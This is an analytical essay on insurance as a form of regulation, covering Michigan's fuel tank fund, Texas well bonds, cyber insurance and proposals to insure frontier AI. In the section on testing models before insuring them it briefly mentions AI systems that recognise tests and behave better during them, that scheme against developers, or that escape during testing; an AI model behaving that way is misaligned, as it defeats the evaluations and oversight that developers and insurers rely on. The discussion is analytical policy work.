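An earlier leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%, and some insurers would not cover the worst tanks. Yin and colleagues compared three insurers' 1997 prices. For a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, one insurer declined and the other two charged $3,800 and $5,610. Prices for a station with three new fibreglass tanks ranged from $825 to $1,350.

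These differences were large enough to affect what owners bought. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saves more than $5,300 in premiums (at a 5% discount rate) and costs about $3,000 more than a single-walled one. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks this year instead of next year saves about $3,300 in premiums, while bringing the work forward costs the owner roughly $2,700. An owner in a state fund would pay the $2,700 and save nothing on premiums, like the developer with a flat premium in the earlier example.

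### What happened when Michigan closed its fund

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created nearly identical funds in 1988 and 1989. By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan would have needed another $234 million, and its legislature closed the fund to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners in Michigan had to find private cover.

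Yin and colleagues collected records on about 236,000 tanks in the three states, along with the leaks reported between 1990 and 2003. They calculated the share of sites that leaked each year and compared the change in Michigan with the change in the other two states. They counted closed sites as well as open ones, so an owner who shut a dangerous station would lower the state's rate. They left out 1995 because the switch came in the middle of that year.

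| State | Cover | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1990–94 | The same, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | State fund, then private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 (61%) |
| Illinois | State fund throughout | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 (46%) |
| Indiana | State fund throughout | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 (49%) |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. That difference is 23% of Michigan's starting rate, which is why the paper reports a fall of more than 20%. With about 26,000 sites, Michigan avoided roughly 400 leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, this saved about $400 million.

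The design avoids a common problem in research on insurance. People who buy more cover often have more accidents, and it's hard to tell whether the cover made them careless or careless people wanted more of it. Here the owners had almost no choice, because the state fund was so cheap that practically everyone used it while it was open, and nobody could join after it closed.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed in business throughout. Owners of these sites cut the number of tanks they used by 16% in Michigan and by 1% in Illinois. The number of tanks over 20 years old at these sites held steady in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois.

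The rest came from sites that closed. The sites that closed in Michigan had leaked nearly twice as often as those that closed in Illinois, though Michigan didn't close a larger share of its sites. More of Michigan's closures also came early, while many old sites in Illinois stayed open until the federal deadline.

Insurers seem to have achieved this mainly through prices. They based premiums on facts that owners could report on a form, such as a tank's age, material and leak history. Some also offered discounts to owners who hired particular companies to test and maintain their tanks. State officials continued to inspect 30% to 40% of Michigan's tanks each year, about the same share as in Illinois. The study is therefore better evidence for risk-based premiums than for insurers as inspectors.

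### Other explanations for the fall in leaks

The size of the measured effect depends partly on the method of comparison. Subtracting Illinois's fall from Michigan's assumes that, without the switch, both states' rates would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites. But Michigan started with older tanks and a higher leak rate, so the federal deadline could prevent more leaks there. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The actual figure of 2.56 is still 27% lower, but on this comparison the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks over eight years instead of 3,200. Using Indiana's percentage gives about 1,600.

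A second worry is that owners may have reported fewer leaks even if just as many occurred. Private policies normally exclude contamination that began before a set date, whereas Michigan's fund had paid for old leaks too, so owners who suspected an old leak had reason to report it before the fund closed. In 1992 the fund's administrator had already announced that the fund would stop taking claims after 90 days, according to the Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013), which Michigan set up to reconsider its policy. The legislature rescued the fund the next year. Both the 1992 announcement and the eventual closure could have moved reports into the years before the switch, making the later fall look steeper.

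Yin and colleagues think under-reporting of leaks was unlikely. Owners who concealed a leak risked fines of $11,000 a day, and the state required an inspection whenever they removed a tank. Buyers usually tested the soil before they bought a site. EPA officials said they had no evidence that privately insured owners reported less. But one insurer told the EPA that some owners tried to clean up leaks themselves until they could no longer control the costs.

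Michigan changed its liability law at about the same time, which Yin and colleagues don't discuss. Tank owners had been strictly liable for leaks. Amendments in 1995 and 1996 made liability depend on who caused the contamination, gave some protection to people who took over polluted sites, and allowed cleanup standards to vary with the danger at each site. Weaker liability should have made owners less careful, so it can't easily explain a real fall in leaks. But it could have changed what owners reported, because a buyer with legal protection has less reason to insist that the seller clean up first.

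The removal of old tanks is the best answer to these doubts, because a change in reporting would not lead owners to dig up steel tanks. Nor would a rush of early claims keep Michigan's leak rate below Illinois's in most of the following eight years. But only one state switched. The paper's margins of error are small because it covers thousands of sites, but they don't account for other things that may have happened in Michigan at the same time. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and Yin and colleagues asked other researchers to test the result there.

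Michigan's owners had cover both before and after 1995, so the comparison also doesn't settle the dispute over whether insured companies cause less harm than uninsured ones. The study shows that risk-based insurance did better than nearly free insurance, which Abraham and Schwarcz would expect too.

### Is insurance easier to enforce than safety rules?

A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), makes a more general case for compulsory insurance. It argues that fines after a leak do little to deter small firms, which can declare bankruptcy, and that maintenance rules fail if the regulator can't afford to visit every station. Checking that an owner has insurance takes much less work than checking that the tanks are maintained. The paper concludes that insurance reduced leaks.

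R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation* reports that, in this study, leaks after the switch were about 65% of the number expected without it. Most of the difference between this 35% fall and the 23% fall in the other paper probably comes from the baseline. By the first paper's figures, Michigan's leak rate would have been about 4.1 per 100 sites if it had fallen by as much as Illinois's. The actual rate was 63% of that.

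Michigan replaced a public fund with insurance, and its state inspectors carried on working. The insurers also relied on federal rules that required owners to install leak detectors and report what they found. The think tank presents the result as private regulators outperforming public ones, and wrongly describes Michigan as having chosen insurance over state inspection.

### Leaks that private policies did not pay for

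Private insurance gave owners better incentives, but it was a less certain source of money for cleanup. The EPA examined 25 tank policies from 12 insurers. They generally met the federal requirements, but 22 of them excluded losses caused by breaking environmental laws. The State of Tennessee warns owners in a guide that most policies pay only if the tank fully complied with the regulations. An owner who knows this has a strong reason to obey the rules, but if he breaks them anyway, the insurer can refuse to pay and the neighbours' water may stay polluted.

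Insurance can also leave old leaks uncovered. One policy covered tanks dating from as early as 1961 but paid only for leaks that began after August 2002. Owners sometimes choose a later start date for coverage because it lowers the premium. After a leak, the insurer and the owner can spend years arguing about how old the contamination is. In one dispute, the insurer offered to pay 35% of the cleanup cost because it thought the pollution dated from before 2000, although a site assessment in 2000 had found none.

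Nobody knows how often insurers refuse to pay. The four large insurers that the EPA interviewed said they rarely rejected a claim completely, but none gave it data to analyse. In a 2009 Michigan survey, 20 insured owners reported the outcome of their claims. Insurers had paid ten in full, partly rejected three and completely rejected seven. Only 62 of the 556 people who received the survey answered it, and owners with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

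In 2013 Michigan's Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board recommended a return to a state fund, which it considered a more predictable way to protect public health. Six of its nine members came from fuel companies or trade groups, whose businesses would benefit from subsidised cover, but the EPA's findings lend some support to the board's argument. Drivers were also still paying about $50 million a year in fuel fees for a fund that current station owners couldn't use, and Michigan had spent part of the money on unrelated programmes.

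One compromise is to use public money for old leaks and private insurance for new ones. Boyd and Kunreuther (1995), in *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk*, found some theoretical support for public financing of tank cleanup. A premium can't prevent a leak that has already happened, so using public money to clean up old leaks need not weaken an owner's incentive to prevent new ones.

### Oil wells in Texas

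Texas provides a more direct test of requiring cover from companies that might otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy. Oil and gas producers must plug their wells after use and pay for any pollution. In 2001 Texas began requiring them to have private cover for damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. Insurers set the price based on each producer's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

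*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare how small and large producers responded. If small firms had been taking risks they couldn't pay for, they should have changed the most. Boomhower found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have been doing more harm than good.

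These results fit Shavell's theory closely. The pattern was similar for Michigan's fuel tanks, where about half of the extra improvement came from the closure of leaky sites. Compulsory cover can therefore reduce harm by changing who stays in the business, even if insurers teach their customers nothing about safety.

Compulsory cover didn't make Texas oil producers pay all their cleanup costs. The state requires them to post bonds, which are a third party's promise to pay if the company does not, and bases the amount on the number of wells. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year, leaving a wave of abandoned wells. The head of a group that monitors the state's oil regulator told the magazine that taxpayers would have to pay to plug them. The problem has continued, and in Haynes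 Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), a bankruptcy lawyer says there often isn't much money left by the time anyone considers environmental costs.

Low limits help explain how both accounts can be true. A modest bond can deter a tiny company from drilling a well it could not afford to plug, but it has much less effect on the decisions of a company with hundreds of wells, whose cleanup costs may far exceed the bond.

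### Pollution insurance in China

Evidence from Chinese industry is less favourable to insurance. Chen and colleagues (2022) found moral hazard among companies with pollution liability insurance, the effect that Abraham and Schwarcz warn about. Much of a factory's pollution comes from everyday decisions about how to run its equipment, and an insurer that rarely visits will find those decisions harder to judge than the age of a steel tank.

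In *Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance of Health Risk and Corporate Environmental Performance*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied listed companies in China's heavily polluting industries, using a published list to identify those with insurance. The insured companies may already have differed from the others, for instance by being more dangerous or under more pressure from local officials. Michigan's switch applied to every tank owner at once, so its results are easier to interpret, though they come from a much simpler kind of risk.

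### Why insurers stopped covering pollution in the 1980s

American insurers once covered some pollution under companies' general liability policies. By the 1970s they were trying to limit this cover to "sudden and accidental" releases. Some courts read the phrase to include slow leaks that the company hadn't expected, so insurers owed money for decades of seepage that they thought they had excluded. The Superfund law, which Congress passed in 1980, can make one company pay to clean up a site that many others also used, even if its own dumping was legal at the time.

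Insurers had not charged for any of this. In the mid-1980s they excluded nearly all pollution from general policies, and the separate market for pollution cover collapsed too. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, published in 1987, examined whether the collapse reflected a basic problem with insuring pollution, a fixable flaw, or a temporary downturn. The R Street Institute quotes Abraham describing insurers as "terrified of insuring against liability for pollution".

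Specialist cover did return. The number of environmental policies has grown since the 1990s, and tank insurance became cheaper and easier to find. The think tank attributes this to Superfund's exclusion of petroleum, which let states write more predictable liability rules for tanks. Its claim that strict liability has held back other kinds of pollution insurance is less convincing, because insurers cover reactor operators, whose liability is close to strict. A more likely reason for insurers to leave is a rule that makes companies pay for old conduct or for other companies' waste, since inspecting a customer today can't reduce what it owes for waste it buried decades ago.

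### Why fuel tanks were easy to insure

Fuel tanks once looked hard to insure. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* grouped them with earthquakes, because experts were unsure both how often losses would occur and how large they would be. But by 1997 a station owner could get quotes from several insurers.

There are many fuel tanks, and they are similar. The EPA estimated in 2010 that American tanks had 6,300 new leaks a year, so an insurer could learn quickly whether its prices were right. Nuclear insurers have had far fewer accidents to learn from.

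Engineers also understood why tanks leaked. Yin, Kunreuther and White cite a Californian study in which more than three-quarters of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Corrosion was the main cause, and fibreglass or a second wall greatly reduced it. An insurer could therefore give a discount for a precaution it knew would work. It could also check the precaution cheaply, from purchase records and routine tests, without watching how the owner ran the station.

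Most leaks were also small enough for the policy to cover. The average cleanup cost $125,000, about an eighth of the usual $1 million limit. Tank insurers therefore bore most of the cost of a typical leak, which gave them a financial reason to prevent it. American Nuclear Insurers, by contrast, would pay only a small part of the cost of a major accident.

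## Cyber insurance: whether insurers made their customers safer

Cyber insurance pays a company's costs after someone breaks into its computers. It is a harder test of whether insurers can prevent losses than fuel tank insurance, because hackers change their methods when companies learn to block the old ones, while tanks corrode in much the same way from one decade to the next. It is also a voluntary product that many insurers compete to sell. Insurers have usually made a profit on it, but there is much less evidence that their customers became safer, and the most striking figures come from a certificate that the British government designed.

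### From breach notices to ransomware

In 2002, after thieves took information about thousands of state employees from a government data centre, California passed the first American law that made companies notify people whose personal data had been stolen. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the cyber insurance market back to this law. (Daniel Schwarcz co-wrote the critique of insurance with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.) People who were notified could sue, and the lawsuits were expensive. A 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it and $170,000 for notifying people.

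Insurers began selling cover for these costs, and some early policies seemed likely to make customers more careful. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, from 2006, describes policies that required customers to maintain the level of security they had declared, and that excluded losses caused by a failure to back up files. It also argues that insurers could base premiums on what a company spent on security, which would give companies a reason to spend more.

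By 2012 the federal government had the same hope. That October the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to a roundtable in Washington and asked them what was holding the market back. Officials expected insurers to do several things better than a regulator could. Insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, and could then offer discounts to companies that adopted them, much as fire insurers do for sprinklers. They could also change their requirements at each annual renewal, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

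The market grew, and insurers extended their cover to ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. In 2019 and 2020 ransomware claims rose far beyond what insurers had expected, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. In 2021 several large insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, to pool their data. In 2022, ten years after the roundtable, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

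### Why premiums didn't follow security

Schwarcz and Wolff offer an explanation for this in two articles. Insurers had little to learn from at first, because companies feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations and usually disclosed attacks only when the law required it. Even after insurers had built up their own claims records, past attacks were a poor guide to future ones because attackers adapted to each new defence.

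Insurers also struggled to tell a careful customer from a careless one. A large company's network contains many kinds of software and hardware, and only skilled people can test it properly. Most insurers sent out long questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if some old accounts still needed only a password. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that an insurer that asked for more risked losing the customer to a competitor with an easier form.

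So most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. That was enough to keep the insurers solvent, but two retailers of the same size would pay about the same even if only one had invested heavily in security. These premiums gave customers the same incentives as the flat premium in the earlier worked example.

Many cyber insurers required encryption, firewalls or multi-factor authentication as a condition of cover, but Schwarcz and Wolff say the insurers often lacked good evidence about which measures mattered most. Their claims files were the obvious source, but these often didn't record which measures the customer had in place when the attack happened, partly because the insurers' own lawyers preferred to leave that out.

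### When lawyers are cheaper than security

After a company suffers a breach, its insurer typically supplies a lawyer, who oversees the technical investigation. People who sue the company may be able to obtain the investigators' report and use it to prove negligence. Some lawyers therefore discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, or from sharing it with the company. The company then finds it harder to fix the fault, and the insurer loses information that could protect its other customers.

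A liability insurer saves money whenever its customer owes less, whether or not anyone suffers less harm. If a dollar spent on lawyers reduces the expected payout more than a dollar spent on security would, the insurer will spend it on lawyers. Trout accepts this criticism and calls the problem the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He reports the same pattern in insurance against employees' discrimination claims, where insurers mostly coach employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

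His remedy is strict liability, since a record of carelessness matters less if the company has to pay anyway. This would help, but the victim would still have to prove that the company's product caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that when a criminal uses an AI tool to write malware, the victim and the insurer may never learn that the tool was involved. A developer's logs could show whether it was, so the developer's insurer might still prefer that it keep fewer of them.

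Trout also warns that an insurer with a monopoly might do less to prevent losses under a negligence rule. Courts usually judge a company's care against common practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry could keep its payouts down by leaving common practice as it was. It would still have reason to bring the worst companies up to common practice, but less reason to pay for research showing that every company should do more.

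### NotPetya and the exclusions for war

An insurer usually protects itself by covering customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. A hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Oregon. But companies in both states use Windows and Amazon's cloud services, so a flaw in either can produce claims from all of them at once.

In June 2017 malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and destroyed the data on their computers. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the total cost at about $10bn, of which about $3bn was insured.

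The drug company Merck claimed $1.4bn under its property insurance for losses from a cyberattack. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In *Merck v. Ace American Insurance* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion applied to military action and not to a cyberattack on ordinary businesses, even if a government was behind it. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

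Insurers had already started writing clearer exclusions. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, told its members to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The requirement applied to policies that began or renewed from the end of March 2023. Many cyber policies also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure. The industry has asked for a government backstop for the largest losses, but nobody has settled which attacks it would cover or what insurers would have to do in return.

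These exclusions keep insurers solvent, but they also remove the insurer's financial reason to prevent the excluded attacks. An insurer that will never pay for damage from a foreign government's attack saves no money by helping its customer prevent one. Likewise, if an AI developer's policy excluded state-backed theft of its models, the insurer might check the developer's defences against ordinary criminals but not against foreign intelligence services.

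A customer may not know which losses its policy covers if coverage depends on who carried out the attack. Governments rarely admit to cyberattacks, and identifying the attacker can take months. An AI developer and its insurer might spend that time arguing over who the attacker was while the victims waited for compensation.

### Trout's defence of cyber insurers

Trout thinks this history shows an industry learning slowly. He says insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on a yearly form. Specialist start-ups made this possible, as did partnerships with cloud companies that can already see much of what an insurer needs to know. Insurers have also largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders on individual computers.

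This answers part of Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about questionnaires, although they report that many insurers still rely on them. It also shows that an insurer can require a sensible precaution without precisely estimating each customer's risk. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI system lacked access controls for it. They use the figure to show how hard AI systems are to assess, but it also suggests that insurers could start by requiring access controls, without new research.

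Trout's main evidence is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. He says insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. For American cyber insurance, the ratio was 32.4% in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. Among insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017. Trout concludes that insurers had priced in the major attacks.

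The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the cyber loss ratio excludes Merck's claim, which was equal to nearly half of NotPetya's insured losses but fell on property insurers. Those insurers had not meant to cover such an attack and had not charged for it. By Trout's standard, a ratio below 40% also suggests that cyber insurers were charging too much.

More importantly, the loss ratio can stay steady while harm grows. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $50 million in claims. If attacks double and it doubles its premiums, it will collect $200 million, pay out $100 million and still have a 50% ratio. Insurers did raise premiums this sharply after the ransomware losses. They can also lower the ratio by excluding more attacks. Trout acknowledges that exclusions contributed to the industry's profits and that the ratio is weak evidence of how well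 insurers price individual customers.

He attributes the high losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on badly protected computers. The pandemic probably made things worse, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims from 2019, before anyone had locked down. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put more of the blame on insurers. They argue that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements earlier, multi-factor authentication might have spread sooner and blunted the surge. (The report's many contributors include employees of insurers, brokers and AI developers, and they do not all endorse every claim in it.)

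Trout's fallback argument is that even crude premiums discourage excess activity. This depends on revenue or deployment being a fair measure of danger, which may not be true for a frontier developer. In his example of an insurable catastrophe, the model escapes during testing, before it has any customers or revenue.

### Did required security measures reduce claims?

Nobody seems to have measured whether cyber insurance made customers safer, as Yin and colleagues did for insurance on Michigan's fuel tanks. The closest thing to a measured effect comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies companies with basic protections, such as up-to-date software and limits on who can use each account. Companies can complete a questionnaire that an assessor verifies, or have an assessor test their systems for a higher-level certificate. Small organisations that pass can get £25,000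 of cyber insurance.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. The shared policy makes the comparison fairer, since both groups had the same cover and reasons to claim. The figure comes from the government's cyber security agency, which promotes the scheme.

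But organisations choose whether to get certified, and the ones that do may already be more careful. In Pye Tait's surveys, certified organisations rated their worry about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. Many certified organisations also thought they would very likely have adopted the protections anyway. Part of the 80% therefore comes from existing differences between the two groups rather than from certification, and the surveys can't show how much.

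Some attacks may also have moved to other companies. Trout notes that better security at one company can make others more attractive targets. If so, certified companies would make fewer claims, but total attacks across the country would fall by less. A company that pays for its own protection would still benefit, but an insurer or government concerned with total losses would benefit less.

The UK government has since said that certified organisations made 92% fewer insurance claims. A raw count would mean very little, because far more organisations are uncertified, but The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* quotes a minister as saying that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. It also reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, and that cyberattacks in Britain were at record levels. With so few organisations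 certified, even a very effective certificate can't do much for national security.

The British figures suggest that basic protections are worth requiring. They are weaker evidence that insurers can act as regulators, because the government wrote the standard and independent assessors check compliance. They also complicate the case against questionnaires, since a short list of specific protections, with someone to verify the answers, may work better than a long form about a company's general approach to security.

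Other researchers have studied individual attacks to try to find out which protections matter. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reconstructed 45 incidents and looked at what could have stopped each one or limited the damage. Nine involved ransomware, where backups could have helped the victim recover. Cyber insurers handle enough claims to do this on a much larger scale, if their lawyers let investigators record the details.

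*On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) used the notices that companies file under US state laws and found that breaches were fairly steady before 2020 and then became more frequent. The growth of the cyber insurance market did not bring the general fall in breaches that officials had hoped for. This doesn't show that insurers failed, because breaches might have risen even faster without insurance.

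Insurers also pay for only a small part of the damage. Trout and Koyejo estimate that policies cover 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach, and between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. The second estimate is hard to reconcile with their report's claim that losses run to tens of trillions of dollars. Even 1% of $10 trillion would be $100bn, about six times the $16bn insurers collect in cyber premiums worldwide. Whatever the true total, cyber insurers have less at stake in a typical loss than tank insurers do.

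### Testing a model before insuring it

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat most of cyber insurance's problems. Companies have little reason to publicise AI failures, the technology changes quickly, and few insurers employ people who can assess it. Many businesses also depend on the same few models. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

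Many AI failures are accidents, such as a model giving a customer the wrong price, whereas most cyber incidents are caused deliberately by people who look for ways around the insurer's requirements. Past failures should therefore be a better guide to future ones for AI than for cyber, but only as long as the developer keeps the same model. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase during a one-year policy.

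Trout proposes that insurers rely less on past claims and more on tests. An insurer can give an AI system thousands of trial tasks at little cost, or hire people to try to make it misbehave, whereas it can't stage a meltdown at a working reactor. If the system invents a refund policy in 20 of 10,000 test conversations, the insurer can estimate losses without waiting years for claims, by multiplying that rate by the number of customer conversations and the usual cost of a refund.

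Tests are much less informative about rare disasters. If a failure has probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, an insurer would need about three million trials without a failure. It might be able to run that many short conversations, but not that many tasks that each take an agent days. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including situations that nobody has thought of. The method would fail if a model could recognise a test and behave better during it, and Trout acknowledges that AI systems that scheme against their developers would bring back the adversary that made cyber risk so difficult.

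Cyber insurers could also have tested their customers by hiring people to break into the customers' networks. They mostly chose not to because it was expensive and customers disliked it. Whether AI insurers run tests will depend less on what is technically possible than on whether they can justify the expense and get customers to agree. They have a better chance with frontier developers, since there are only a few and each would need a very large policy. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give policies above about $100 million far more attention than smaller ones.

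AI insurers could also reuse their tests. Every company's network is different, but three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Examining one model could therefore help insurers price thousands of policies. But a fault the examiners missed could also produce thousands of claims at once, which is one reason insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to add these exclusions.

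Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to share data more readily than cyber insurers did. Data on how often a model invents facts contains no personal information, is of little use to an attacker, and will be out of date within months, so an insurer gains little by keeping it private. But this reasoning overlooks the fear of lawsuits, which kept many cyber findings off the record. A record that a developer knew how often its safeguards failed would be valuable to anyone suing it.

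Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require audits, tests and incident reports before serious harm occurs, but they admit that regulators, like insurers, will struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Trout, defending insurers, also says regulators will struggle, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Government rules have one clear advantage over a competitive insurance market, because a developer can't escape an audit by switching to a less demanding insurer. A law that made every developer buy cover from the same insurer could have a similar effect.

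Reporting rules alone would not give developers enough incentive to take expensive precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff praise California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. These reports could give insurers and regulators the data that cyber insurers lacked. But by Schwarcz and Wolff's account, the law caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A fine of that size would do little to persuade a developer to spend $300 million on a precaution.

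## September 2001 and Fukushima: losses larger than the insurance

Lloyd's told its members to exclude the worst state-backed cyberattacks before one had bankrupted them. Insurers had not excluded terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, which cost them about $32.5bn. In 2011, the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan did the public more than 80 times as much damage as the operator's compulsory insurance could cover. In response to these disasters, the American government agreed to share insurers' future losses from terrorism, and the Japanese government advanced the operator money to compensate victims. Both measures dealt with the shortage of money, but neither gave companies much financial reason to prevent the next disaster.

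### What makes a loss insurable

Insurers do best with losses that are independent, measurable, accidental and affordable to cover. House fires meet these conditions reasonably well. A fire in one town rarely causes a fire in the next, insurers have long records of what fires cost, few owners burn down their own homes, and the premium is small compared with the value of the house.

Catastrophes usually fail the test of independence. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 buildings, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, so that it expects to pay $100 million a year. The standard deviation of its total payout, a measure of how much the total varies from year to year, is

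*σ·√(n·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ))*

where *n* is the number of buildings, *σ* the standard deviation of the loss on one building (about $99,500) and *ρ* the correlation between the losses on any two. If the losses are independent, *ρ* is zero and the result is about $10 million. The insurer will then rarely pay more than $130 million in a year. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to $100 million.

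In the extreme case, one event destroys all the buildings at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion to be sure of paying. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting the other $9.9 billion at risk, the premium rises by nearly $500 million, or nearly five times the expected claims. Many customers would refuse to pay that, so a loss can be uninsurable even when everyone agrees on its probability.

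For most catastrophes nobody does agree. Insurers estimate a probable maximum loss, which Trout defines as the largest loss an insurer could reasonably expect from one event, such as one with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a given year. They can check hurricane estimates against a century of storms, but they have much less to check terrorism estimates against, because attackers choose their targets and change their plans. An attack is an accident from the building owner's point of view, but its likelihood depends on the attackers' intentions.

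An insurer can usually insure part of a bad risk by setting a policy limit, excluding the worst causes of loss or buying reinsurance. American Nuclear Insurers covers reactors this way, up to $500 million per site. The rest of the loss falls on the policyholder, the victims or the government.

### The withdrawal of terrorism cover

Before September 2001, ordinary American business policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. According to Trout, American insurers had not changed this after earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars. The September attacks did about $80bn of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5bn in the dollars of the time. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the insured loss at $59bn in 2024 dollars and the reinsurers' share at about two-thirds.

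Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism. Insurers that kept covering it would have had to bear the whole loss themselves, so most excluded it too. Those that still covered it charged far more. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The old price had not included the risk of a catastrophic attack, and the new one probably reflected fear and a shortage of capital as much as any estimate of how often terrorists would attack an airport.

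The shortage of terrorism cover affected businesses that had nothing to do with the attacks. Banks often require borrowers to insure their buildings or aircraft, so a developer who couldn't buy the cover might not get a loan. Trout writes that major construction projects and commercial aviation "ground to a halt".

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002

Congress meant the Act to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up enough capital to cover terrorism themselves. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most kinds of business insurance, on roughly the same terms as cover for other losses. Insurers can set their own price, subject to state law, and customers can decline the cover. The Act doesn't apply to homeowners', life or health insurance.

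In return, the government shares the insurers' losses from a large attack. The Treasury Secretary must first certify that the event was an act of terrorism that caused at least $5 million of insured damage. The definition requires an attempt to coerce the public or influence the government, so the same damage caused accidentally by an AI model would not qualify.

Federal payments begin only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount. If total losses exceed $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay for the excess.

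An insurer with $10bn of eligible premiums and $7bn of losses from an attack would pay a $2bn deductible and 20% of the remaining $5bn, for a total of $3bn. The government would pay the other $4bn.

The government later recovers some of its money through a surcharge on business insurance. The amount depends on the industry's retention, a threshold that the Treasury calculates each year from insurers' deductibles. It is $58.7bn for 2026. If *L* is the total insured loss, *M* the retention and *U* the part of the loss that insurers bear themselves, the government must collect

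*1.4·(min(M, L) − U)*

whenever this is positive. In the following examples, the deductibles are invented because they would depend on which insurers the attack hit.

| | $40bn attack | $90bn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $20bn | $40bn |
| Insurers' share of the rest | $4bn | $10bn |
| Government's share of the rest | $16bn | $40bn |
| Surcharges the government must collect | $22.4bn | $12.2bn |

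The government would make a profit on the smaller attack. It would be $27.8bn short on the larger one unless the Treasury Secretary used a separate power to recover more through a surcharge of up to 3%. Taxpayers therefore provide cash quickly after any large attack but bear a lasting loss only after a very large one.

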